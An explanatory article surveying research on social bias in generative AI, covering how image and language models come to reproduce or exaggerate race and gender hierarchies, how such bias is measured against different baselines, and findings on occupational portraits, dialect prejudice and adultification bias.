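# Bias and social hierarchy in generative AI, and attempts to use the same models against it

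## What bias in a generative model is and how it is measured

A generative model learns patterns from a large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text, images or video. Some of those patterns concern people, and the output can treat one group differently from another. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, two prompts (written requests) that differed in one word. The model drew "a blonde woman leading a meeting" as described, but for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" it drew a woman in a wheelchair watching another woman lead. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, cites this result as an especially clear case of an association the user never asked for.

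The second picture follows a social hierarchy, a lasting ranking of groups in status, wealth or power, such as one by race, gender or caste. Researchers divide the harm such outputs can do into two kinds. Allocational harm occurs when a system denies a group a job, a loan or another good. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, give the example of a woman who gets a lower credit limit than her husband even though they share a financial history. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves it out. Any harm in the wheelchair picture is representational, because the picture denied nobody a job or another good.

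Most prompts name no group, but they can still produce stereotyped images. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on work by Bianchi's team, reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced stereotypes in response to ordinary words for traits, jobs and objects, whether or not the prompt mentioned anyone's identity.

### How a ranking gets from the web into an output

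Bias starts with who appears on the web and what other people wrote about them. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures that developers have used to train image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran software over nearly all of it and found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the pictures to label by apparent gender and race. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labeled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group, and could not determine the race of more than half.

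The team then selected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime words. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared 57% more often in that set, people labelled Black 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about triple. People labelled White or East Asian each appeared 22% less often. The labels record only appearance, and two human annotators agreed with each other little more than they agreed with the software, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

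Text collections also have gaps. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, a collection behind several open language models (generative models that produce text). Even the low counts may be too high, because many of the texts the software picked out were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Three native speakers also judged a sample from another collection, C4. Their ratings suggest that more than a quarter of the texts in the variety might be unfit for a model to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes, though the three barely agreed on which texts those were.

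Captions are a further source of selection, because people tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that in Stable Diffusion's training data, captions stated the gender in 68% of pictures of female mechanics and 30% of pictures of male mechanics. A model trained on such pairs therefore learns from pictures in which most of the women are labelled "female mechanic" and most of the men just "mechanic". Ferreira describes the women as socially marked and the men as the default.

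Developers then discard most of the raw material. A common method for pictures uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, and keeps only the top-scoring pairs. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the usual cut, which keeps 30%, and checked about 11,000 pictures that contained a single face. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before the filter and by 63.9% after it. The filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" at higher rates than captions naming other identities, and removed text in non-Western languages more often than text in Western ones. However, pictures that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed most often, and those it grouped with Asian faces passed least often.

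Text filters use word lists or classifiers that score a passage for toxicity. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences about cisgender people. Two linguistics students reread 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

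The way a model generates pictures can exaggerate a skew in its training data. Suppose 60% of the training pictures for some word show men. A model that matched the training proportions would show men 60% of the time, while one that always produced the most likely picture would show men every time. Working systems can fall anywhere between the two, because developers tune them toward typical outputs, which tend to look better and fit the prompt more closely.

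In image generators the usual tuning device is guidance. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and then moves past the first in the direction that leads away from the second:

guided estimate = s(prompt) + w × [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)]

A large w pulls every picture toward the average for its label. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on collections with a known skew, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same trained model produced pictures that were less skewed than its training pictures with low w and few steps, and more skewed with high w. Changing the number of steps also moved the share of Stable Diffusion's pictures that matched the gender stereotype for the prompt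 "A portrait photo of a lawyer" between 94.9% and 98.7%.

Guidance can't be the whole cause, because *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) documents shifts between training data and output in models that use neither prompts nor guidance. The shifts were larger in BigGAN, an older design, than in diffusion models, the step-by-step kind just described.

Girrbach and colleagues examined how much of a model's gender bias comes directly from its training data. They compared the share of women in the training pictures with the skew in the model across more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". A linear fit accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between categories, in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Indirect associations, non-linear effects of training and amplification by the model could all contribute to the rest. The team reached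 no conclusion about race because too few non-white people appeared alongside the category words.

After initial training, companies usually put language models through alignment training, which teaches them to give answers people approve of. This changes the models' answers but may leave the underlying associations in place. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 language models for gender stereotypes and found that instruction tuning, a common part of alignment training, did not consistently weaken them. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes. It also matters whose approval is used in training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the collection of alignment data among the steps that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Edenberg and Wood warn that a model trained to refuse offensive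 requests may learn to associate a marginalised group itself with forbidden content.

The product adds the last layer. It may rewrite the prompt without showing the user, as ChatGPT does before DALL-E 3 generates an image. It may also run guardrails, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Among the sentences Stranisci and colleagues examined, the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Guardrails can therefore further reduce the representation of a group that filters had already made less common in the training data.

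How a model's bias affects people depends as much on where the model is used as on the model itself. In 2022, Prisma Labs' app Lensa used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into stylised portraits. It portrayed one reporter's male colleagues as astronauts and warriors, but gave the reporter, an Asian woman, topless and sexualised images of herself. A laboratory test would have measured the same tendency as a percentage.

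### Skewed compared with what?

To put a number on bias, a researcher needs a baseline, the distribution against which to compare the output. Three are in common use: equal shares for each group, the shares in the actual workforce, and the shares in the training data. Bias amplification is then the skew of the output minus the skew of the baseline. Seshadri and colleagues measure skew as distance from an even split, so with G as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and B as the percentage in the baseline:

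amplification = |G − 50| − |B − 50|

In a hypothetical occupation, women make up 48% of the workforce and 40% of the people in its training pictures, but the image generator shows women 18% of the time. The output skew, measured from an even split, is 50 − 18 = 32 points.

| Baseline | Women in baseline | Baseline skew | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0 points | 32 points |
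| Workforce | 48% | 2 points | 30 points |
| Training pictures | 40% | 10 points | 22 points |

Every row describes the same model and the same pictures. Comparing the output with equal shares shows how far it is from parity, while comparing it with the workforce shows how far it is from current conditions, including the effects of any discrimination that shaped that workforce. Comparing it with the training pictures shows whether the model added bias to what it received. Roos and colleagues point out that without this last comparison, nobody can tell whether to fix the data or the way the model generates. An output of 40% women would show no amplification relative to the training pictures but would still be 8 percentage points below the workforce share.

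The formula also does not account for the direction of the skew. If women made up 60% of the workforce, the baseline skew would be 10 points and the amplification 22, although the generator had turned a female majority into a small minority. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where the direction flips.

Measured amplification also depends on which training pictures are used as the baseline. The study covered 62 occupations, with 500 pictures per occupation for each of four prompts. Compared with all training pictures whose captions mentioned the job, Stable Diffusion amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 percentage points. But those captions often specify gender, as in "female engineer", while the test prompts never do. In the researchers' illustration, women appear in 25% of all engineer pictures in the training data, 10% of those whose captions lack gender words, and 10%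 of the generated pictures. When the researchers excluded captions with gender words and kept those most similar to the prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

The same thing could happen to the invented occupation. Suppose half its captions state a gender and the pictures with those captions show 62% women, while the pictures with the other captions show 18%. The average is still 40%, but the amplification is zero when the model's output is compared only with the pictures whose captions, like a plain prompt, state no gender.

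This only partly clears the model of bias. The 0.68 figure understates the problem, since many of those captions specified which gender to draw; on captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. And someone who types "engineer" gets a woman one time in ten, whichever baseline a researcher prefers. The finding does change the diagnosis, though, because much of the apparent amplification came from how people write captions.

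Ferreira raises a more basic problem, which is that generic scenes have no correct proportions for a picture to match. A prompt such as "a technology conference" does not specify a place or time, and a conference in Silicon Valley would have a different mix of people from one in Nairobi. On this view, the evidence of bias is the pattern across many scenes, where dominant groups fill the default roles and others appear as exceptions.

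### Paired tests and implicit association tests

A paired test changes only the group in an otherwise identical input and compares the outputs, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline. The two meeting prompts are such a pair, but one picture from each proves little, so a proper test repeats the comparison many times.

Rowe and colleagues built their test from sentences linked to 16 gender stereotypes. In English, they attributed each sentence to a man in one version and a woman in the other, as in "I am emotional," he said, and "I am emotional," she said. Many other languages mark gender within the sentence itself. In Slovak, for example, a man is "emotívny" and a woman is "emotívna". The researchers computed the probability that a language model assigns to each version, adjusted for length, and divided the masculine version's probability by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the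 model favors neither version.

The raw scores depended on the language. In one model, Aya 8B, English sentences scored 0.43 for feminine stereotypes and 0.57 for masculine ones, while Swedish sentences scored 0.21 and 0.38. The gap between the two kinds of stereotype is a steadier measure, at 0.14 in English and 0.17 in Swedish. The Swedish scores alone would suggest that the model prefers "she" even for toughness and leadership.

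A well-built paired test changes only the group term, so it can show that the term made the difference. It cannot show which groups a model depicts when the prompt does not specify one. It can also mislead when the change carries extra information, as a first name may suggest age and class as well as race. Tests that compare probabilities are also only an indirect measure of bias in the text users read.

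The implicit association test, introduced by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues in 1998, is designed to measure how strongly people link concepts in their minds. A person sorts words or pictures as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with career words and women's names share the other with family words. In another round, the pairing is swapped. If the person sorts faster with the first pairing, researchers infer a stronger mental link between men and careers. They often report the difference between two groups of people as an effect size d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small.

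The test can detect associations that people would not admit to in a questionnaire, and it is suited to comparing groups, such as people who have looked at different sets of pictures. It cannot show that anyone endorses an association or will act on it. An individual's score also varies too much between sittings to be used to judge that person.

Computer scientists have adapted the human test for models. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Word Embedding Association Test draws directly on it, replacing sorting speed with closeness between the numerical representations of words. Girrbach and colleagues use a version for CLIP, which takes a category's average similarity to pictures of women, subtracts its average similarity to pictures of men, and divides the result by the spread. Such a score involves no hesitation or unspoken belief. It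 also depends on the probe pictures, and with three different sets, training data could account for between 57% and 71% of the variation.

### The dispute over the word "bias"

Roos and colleagues ran some of their experiments on handwritten digits, with a background colour tied to each digit. Bias is measured as the share of outputs that match the pairing, both for a model that puts too many zeros on red and for one that draws too many old men. It is disputed whether both should be called bias.

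Edenberg and Wood report that the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, for any "deviation from a standard", where the standard may be statistical, legal or moral. On Danks and London's account, algorithmic bias is not a single coherent thing, so a critic should say which standard a system departs from. They add that a deliberate statistical bias can do good by offsetting a moral one, and that a demand to end all bias would rule out this remedy.

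Blodgett and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system's behaviour biased should also state what is harmful about it, to whom and why, with reference to the social hierarchy involved. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that about a third gave no apparent moral reason for the work. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The hierarchy matters because beliefs about which variety of English is correct turn into beliefs about the people who speak it, so a system that treats one variety as defective helps to justify a ranking of people. By this test, the example of the red zeros does not count as bias, because it harms nobody, but the example of the woman in the wheelchair still does.

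Edenberg and Wood object on political grounds to the neutral definition of bias as any deviation from any standard. Under that definition, no system can be free of bias, so a company can dismiss the public's complaint as a demand for the impossible. They also show how a company can shift blame by pointing to the source of a bias. After the complaints about Lensa, Prisma Labs explained that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases. Edenberg and Wood answer that people chose to train on unfiltered content, and that the result was foreseeable.

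Passing a statistical test also does not settle the moral question. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts, predicted almost as well for Black men as for white men, but it produced many more false alarms about Black defendants.

Edenberg and Wood concede that a definition based on justice has a weakness too, because people disagree about justice and a company could use that disagreement as an excuse just as easily. They reply by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people share enough convictions, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, to settle the clear cases. This is persuasive for the Lensa portraits, but it helps less with the invented occupation, where people who all reject discrimination could disagree about whether 40% women would be an acceptable output.

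The neutral definition doesn't settle that either, since somebody has to pick the standard before measuring the difference from it. It remains the better tool for finding a cause, and Roos and colleagues needed it to separate the effect of guidance from the effect of the data. But meeting Blodgett's demand takes little extra work, since a researcher who reports an amplification of 22 points can add who is disadvantaged by it and why the training pictures were the right comparison.

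## Portraits of workers made by generative models

Researchers often test image generators on jobs because a prompt such as "a photo of a lawyer" specifies no gender or race, and they can compare the images with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on the people who do each job. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 portraits for each of ten occupations. They classed all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women, and 99% of the software developers as white, although only 56% of US software developers identified as white.

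The pictures of chefs and cooks showed most clearly that the model followed a social hierarchy. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Stable Diffusion generated mostly white chefs and mostly non-white cooks. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, so the model was not just exaggerating the makeup of the workforce.

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) analysed 5,100 Stable Diffusion pictures, 300 for each of seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs and three prompts about crime. Reporters judged each person's gender by eye. Software averaged the colour of the facial skin and sorted it into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges, compared with 34% of real US judges. People with darker skin appeared in 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers, although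 70% of US fast-food workers are White. The pictures of CEOs and lawyers were closer to reality. More than 80% of them showed people with lighter skin, and more than 80% of real CEOs and lawyers are White. Stability AI, which distributes the model, replied that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on."

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, asked whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They gave four generations of the model five gender-neutral phrasings for each of 20 occupations and made 8,000 pictures. DeepFace, a program that estimates gender and race from a face, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. In the US workforce, the share of men averages about 50% across these occupations.

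| Model | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, ten historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Women's share of the pictures fell furthest below their share of the workforce in SDXL, one of the most widely used versions of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown call this a deployment gap, because people who stay with SDXL don't benefit from the later improvement. That improvement also varied by occupation. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

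Some of the widest gaps were in jobs that men and women do in nearly equal numbers. Women hold 48% of US science jobs but appeared in only 1–18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model. They hold 46% of cleaning jobs but appeared in 8–20% of the pictures of cleaners. Both workforce figures are averages over very different jobs. About 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists are women, so if the pictures of scientists represent something like physicists, the gap could be as small as 2 points. The figure for cleaners combines janitors (29% women) with maids and housekeepers (89%). Even compared with janitors alone, the share of women in the pictures was 9–21 points too low.

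DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the people in the ten historically female jobs as men, including 40% of SDXL's nurses. This is the most surprising result and also the least secure. In *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025), nine people labelled pictures from a version of SDXL and identified nearly all the nurses as women. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports men in only 22.5% of pictures for stereotypically female professions, and in 93% for stereotypically male ones.

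Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. So may picture size, since Gupta and Brown ran SDXL at 512 pixels a side, half its normal width. DeepFace could also have misclassified some pictures. One of the researchers checked 50 random pictures and agreed with the software on 48, but the pool covered 20 occupations, so the sample would contain only two or three nurses. The results for programmers, engineers and firefighters are much more reliable, because at least 94% of them were men in every open model's pictures.

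### Current image generators

The newest open model in *Newer Is Not Fairer* dates from 2024. Gupta and Brown also tested a more recent commercial system, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, by generating 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 80% of its programmers, compared with 97–100% in the open models, and 70% of its firefighters, compared with 94–100%. All its construction workers were men. With so few pictures, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points for several of these figures, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

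Two commercial systems from early 2026 had strong, opposite gender defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, as available on 28 January. The prompts asked only for "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". GPT's people were 70.6% men, while Gemini's were 93.7% women. DeepFace labelled more than 96% of all the people as white, and none in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. GPT's gender split depended heavily on the wording, with "a human being" producing men 99.2% of the time and "someone" producing women 72.5% of the time.

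Balestrio's prompts mention no job, so the results show only that a male default is no longer universal, not how either system portrays workers. A company's own changes may be one reason. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that one system's pictures favoured women, and they suggest this was because OpenAI altered users' prompts behind the scenes.

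The most recent evidence on jobs comes from a small test of Midjourney, another commercial image generator. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, prompted it twice for each of 67 occupations, once by name ("portrait of a doctor") and once by description ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described it. The picture changed from a man to a woman under the description for 13 occupations, including architect, astronaut and firefighter, and from a woman to a man for only two. One picture per prompt is too few to judge any single occupation, but a 13-to-2 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

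### Race and the status of a job

Sufian and colleagues studied race and gender together. They tested the five open image generators that had the most likes in August 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model made 100 pictures for each of ten jobs. Nine raters from five racial backgrounds independently labelled every picture. The researchers used the majority label and excluded pictures without one.

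All five models showed nurses and caregivers as nearly all women, and CEOs, politicians, lawyers and doctors as mostly men. Two of the models generated no female CEOs, and in a third, FLUX.1-dev, 3% of CEOs were women.

Race varied much more from model to model. Every CEO generated by FLUX.1-dev was White. Kandinsky 3.0's portraits were 70–90% White for most jobs, and the one exception was caregiver, a low-status job, where 75% were Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest racial mix, and 27% of its lawyers were Black. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed 95–99% of people as East Asian in every job except politician, where 98% were White.

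Sufian and colleagues conclude that White men dominate the high-status jobs in every model. Their figures for Qwen-Image contradict this, because its CEOs were all men but almost all East Asian. It would be fairer to say that the gender ranking recurs wherever a model was made, while the default race can vary with the model's origin. They also write that the models "amplify" social skew, but their figures can't show this because they compare models and jobs with one another, not with a workforce or training-data baseline.

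### The same job in nine languages

In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues tested whether the language of a prompt changes who appears in the pictures. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages and ran them through five models, which produced more than 1.8 million pictures. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have separate masculine and feminine nouns for most jobs. English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender.

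The researchers used equal shares as their baseline. With P as one gender's share of the pictures for a prompt, the score is

bias = average over all prompts of |P − 0.5|

A score of 0 means an even gender split for every prompt, and 0.5 means that each prompt produces only one gender. Because of chance, a generator with equal odds of producing either gender in each of 100 pictures would still score about 0.04.

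All five models scored well above chance, but a language's grammar did not predict the size of the skew. MultiFusion was far more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages have gendered job nouns. The skew was also substantial in languages without such nouns.

Rewording the prompts helped somewhat. An explicitly feminine noun produced almost only women, so the models could draw a female firefighter when asked. Describing the job without naming it, as Kamali and colleagues did with Midjourney, lowered the score on average but left it far from an even split. It also made the pictures match the job title less closely and increased the number of attempts needed to produce 100 visible faces, typically from 109 to 122 in MultiFusion.

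German also has the gender star, which joins the masculine and feminine forms of a noun, so that "Jurist\*in" covers lawyers of any gender. Using the star in a prompt often changed the portrait from a man to a woman, but rarely from a woman to a man. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to how the model splits words. It breaks "Jurist\*in" into a stem, a star and a feminine ending, so the word differs from "Juristin", a female lawyer, only by a symbol that probably has little effect.

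A low score can be misleading. When a prompt was in a language missing from a model's training data, the score fell close to chance because the model could barely interpret the prompt and produced almost random images.

TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) presents its results as evidence that models amplify gender bias as well as reflect it. The word "magnify" needs the same caution as "amplify" in *T2IBias*, because distance from equal shares cannot distinguish amplification from reflection. Friedrich and colleagues write that no single reference distribution is correct, and that they chose equal shares because a model with users all over the world has no obvious workforce to match.

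### How much of the skew is amplification?

Stability AI in effect told Bloomberg that its model passes on the bias in its data. Seshadri and colleagues could test this because the training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion are public. They first found that the model amplified the bias by 12.57 points, but the figure shrank once they allowed for differences between captions and prompts, such as the gender words that caption writers add to pictures of female mechanics. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, and none of the test prompts did.

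Leaving out captions that state a gender cut the measured amplification by 31%, to 8.66 points. Choosing the captions worded most like the prompts, whether or not they stated a gender, cut it by 46%, to 6.76 points. Matching the wording also removes differences in meaning. Captions with the word "president", for example, covered heads of companies and local associations, while the model mostly drew what looked like US presidents. Combining the two methods cut the amplification by 65%.

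The amplification that remains after both corrections also depends on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" a worker. Attorneys were mostly men in the portraits but mostly women in pictures of an attorney "at work". Seshadri and colleagues conclude that subtler differences between captions and prompts may explain some of the remaining amplification, but they have not shown that these differences explain all of it.

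The result supports Stability AI's description of its model more than the headline claim that the model amplifies bias. It doesn't change the gap between the model's portraits and the actual workforce, and it covers only gender in two early versions of one model. Outsiders can't repeat the test on systems from OpenAI, Google or Midjourney because the companies don't publish their training images.

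### Labelling people who don't exist

Invented people have no recorded race or gender, so the researchers had to infer both from the portraits, whereas workforce statistics are based on how real people describe themselves.

Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to infer the race and gender of each generated face. They took photographs of real people with self-reported race and gender, averaged CLIP's numerical representations for each group, and assigned each generated face to the group with the nearest average. The only racial categories were White, Black and Asian, so a face that viewers would take for Latino had to go into one of those three. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so a bias in CLIP could affect both the pictures and their labels.

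Bloomberg avoided racial categories by measuring skin colour, which it acknowledges is not the same as race, but this makes its comparison with workforce statistics less exact. Some people who identify as White have skin that the Fitzpatrick scale counts as darker, so the 70% of pictures showing darker skin and the 70% of workers recorded as White are not strictly opposites.

Skin colour is hard to measure as well. Balestrio used the background to correct each picture for lighting, and excluded eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The women still measured darker than the men, perhaps partly because the generators had given them blush and warm-toned make-up. DeepFace also classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures as white, even though their measured skin tones covered a much wider range than those in GPT's.

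Gender labels have their own errors. Bloomberg had reporters label gender because software often mistakes women of colour for men. Seshadri and colleagues kept only faces whose gender CLIP classified with at least 90% confidence, which excludes ambiguous faces. All these image studies sort people mainly into men and women, so they can't show whether a model ever depicts non-binary people.

Human raters avoid some of these mistakes, but in *T2IBias* they still had to decide whether an invented face was East Asian or Southeast Asian. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's judgments of bias in pictures from five image generators and found that the established measures only partly matched these judgments.

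How serious the problem is depends on how the label is used. For representational harm, an impression is arguably the right thing to measure, since viewers also have only the picture's appearance to go by. A comparison with the workforce is less reliable because it compares impressions of pictures with workers' descriptions of themselves. The gap between 3% and 34% for judges is too wide for labelling errors to explain, but a gap of a few points would mean little.

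### Workers described in words

Written portraits avoid the problem because they can include the person's gender and race explicitly. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate more than 1.5 million personas of US workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography.

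The models mostly gave workers in the same job the same gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every persona the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of personas and Gemini to 89%.

The language models often gave workers a different gender than the image models did. Women make up 23% of US chefs. Stable Diffusion's chefs were overwhelmingly men in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, but all four language models wrote mostly female chefs. Women made up 78% of Gemini's engineers, compared with 15% of engineers in the workforce, while 96–97% of the engineers in Gupta and Brown's pictures were men. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those a mostly male occupation became mostly female. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety measures in some models overcorrect.

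White workers dominate most of the pictures, but the personas under-represented them by an average of 31 percentage points. Black workers were also under-represented, by 9 points, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

An average can hide two different distortions, so the researchers fitted a curve for each group:

log-odds of the group's share in the personas = α + β × (its workforce share − the median workforce share)

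α is the general shift up or down in a group's share at a typical occupation, and β is how steeply the group's share of personas rises as its share of the real job rises. A curve steeper than the workforce's own means that the models exaggerate existing segregation. Asian workers had a small upward shift of 3.4 points but the strongest exaggeration. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists, for example, was 87 points above the real share. Black workers almost vanished from most occupations and remained visible in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. Their curve was too flat, which by itself would look like a reduction in stereotyping.

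Attempts to diversify the output seem to have worked only in some cases. Gemini's personas were almost as racially diverse as the real workforce, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Across the occupations with usable data, US men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but three of the four models usually gave both the same salary.

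## Stereotypes in what language models write

Most current language models answer no when asked whether one group of people is lazier or more criminal than another. But they can still rank groups when they write a story, describe a character or decide a case. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for African American English, which Deas and colleagues call African American Language, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

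The researchers took social media posts in African American English and paired each with a version in standard American English that meant the same. One pair opens "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says ... is" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "brilliant". Each word got a score:

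association = average over all pairs of log [ p(word after African American English) / p(word after standard English) ]

A positive score ties the word to speakers of the dialect. The prompts never mention race, so this is a paired test of dialect.

The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. They associated Black dialect with stereotypes more negative than any about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments. When prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the models produced much more favourable words. In *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, Gupta reports that models generated words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent" about Black people, but "suspicious" and "ignorant" about people who used the dialect.

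The use of African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and most of the jobs they tied most closely to standard English require a university degree. In mock trials where the only evidence was a piece of text from the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the choice was between life and death, they chose death for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court decides this way, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's choice.

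Training on human feedback, a common form of alignment training, made the open statements about Black people more favourable. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that it had no impact on dialect prejudice or other covert racism, so the gap between what the models said openly and their covert bias widened. A likely reason is that the people giving the feedback can mark down an insult but never see that a sentence in dialect has made the word "lazy" slightly more probable.

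### Newer models and indirect questions

Later researchers mostly signalled a person's group with a name. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked them to put one next to each word in a list that included words such as "home" and "work". Models that passed direct tests of bias still sorted the words along stereotyped lines, and stronger associations went with more biased decisions. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 completed a template as "Women are nurses as Men are surgeons", but tended to label such sentences as wrong when asked to evaluate them.

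Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, found a sharp split of this kind within GPT-4o. Adultification is the tendency to treat Black girls as older, more defiant and more sexually experienced than White girls of the same age, and it contributes to harsher punishment in schools. The chatbots Castleman and Korolova questioned could define the term accurately.

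The researchers first asked models from Meta and OpenAI to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "defiant" and "mature". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 and White girls 3.10. Only GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than White girls. Most models also rated Black girls higher for being sweet, kind and gentle, though by a smaller margin, so part of the difference comes from a general tendency to rate them higher.

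Next, the models had to invent profiles for two girls, identified only by names such as Erin and Latasha, and assign them outcomes. In the school scenario, the models chose between suspension and detention. The bias score is the share of girls with Black-sounding names who got the harsher or more "adult" outcome, minus the share of girls with White-sounding names who did.

| Model | Guilty of a crime | Suspension | Kissing on a date | Sexual-health test |
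|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

If one girl in every pair gets the suspension, a score of 0.16 means Black-named girls received 58% of suspensions. GPT-4o's scores for suspension, dating and the health test were statistically significant, while none of GPT-3.5's scores against Black girls were. The newer model therefore did worse, even though it had given the least adultifying answers to the direct questions.

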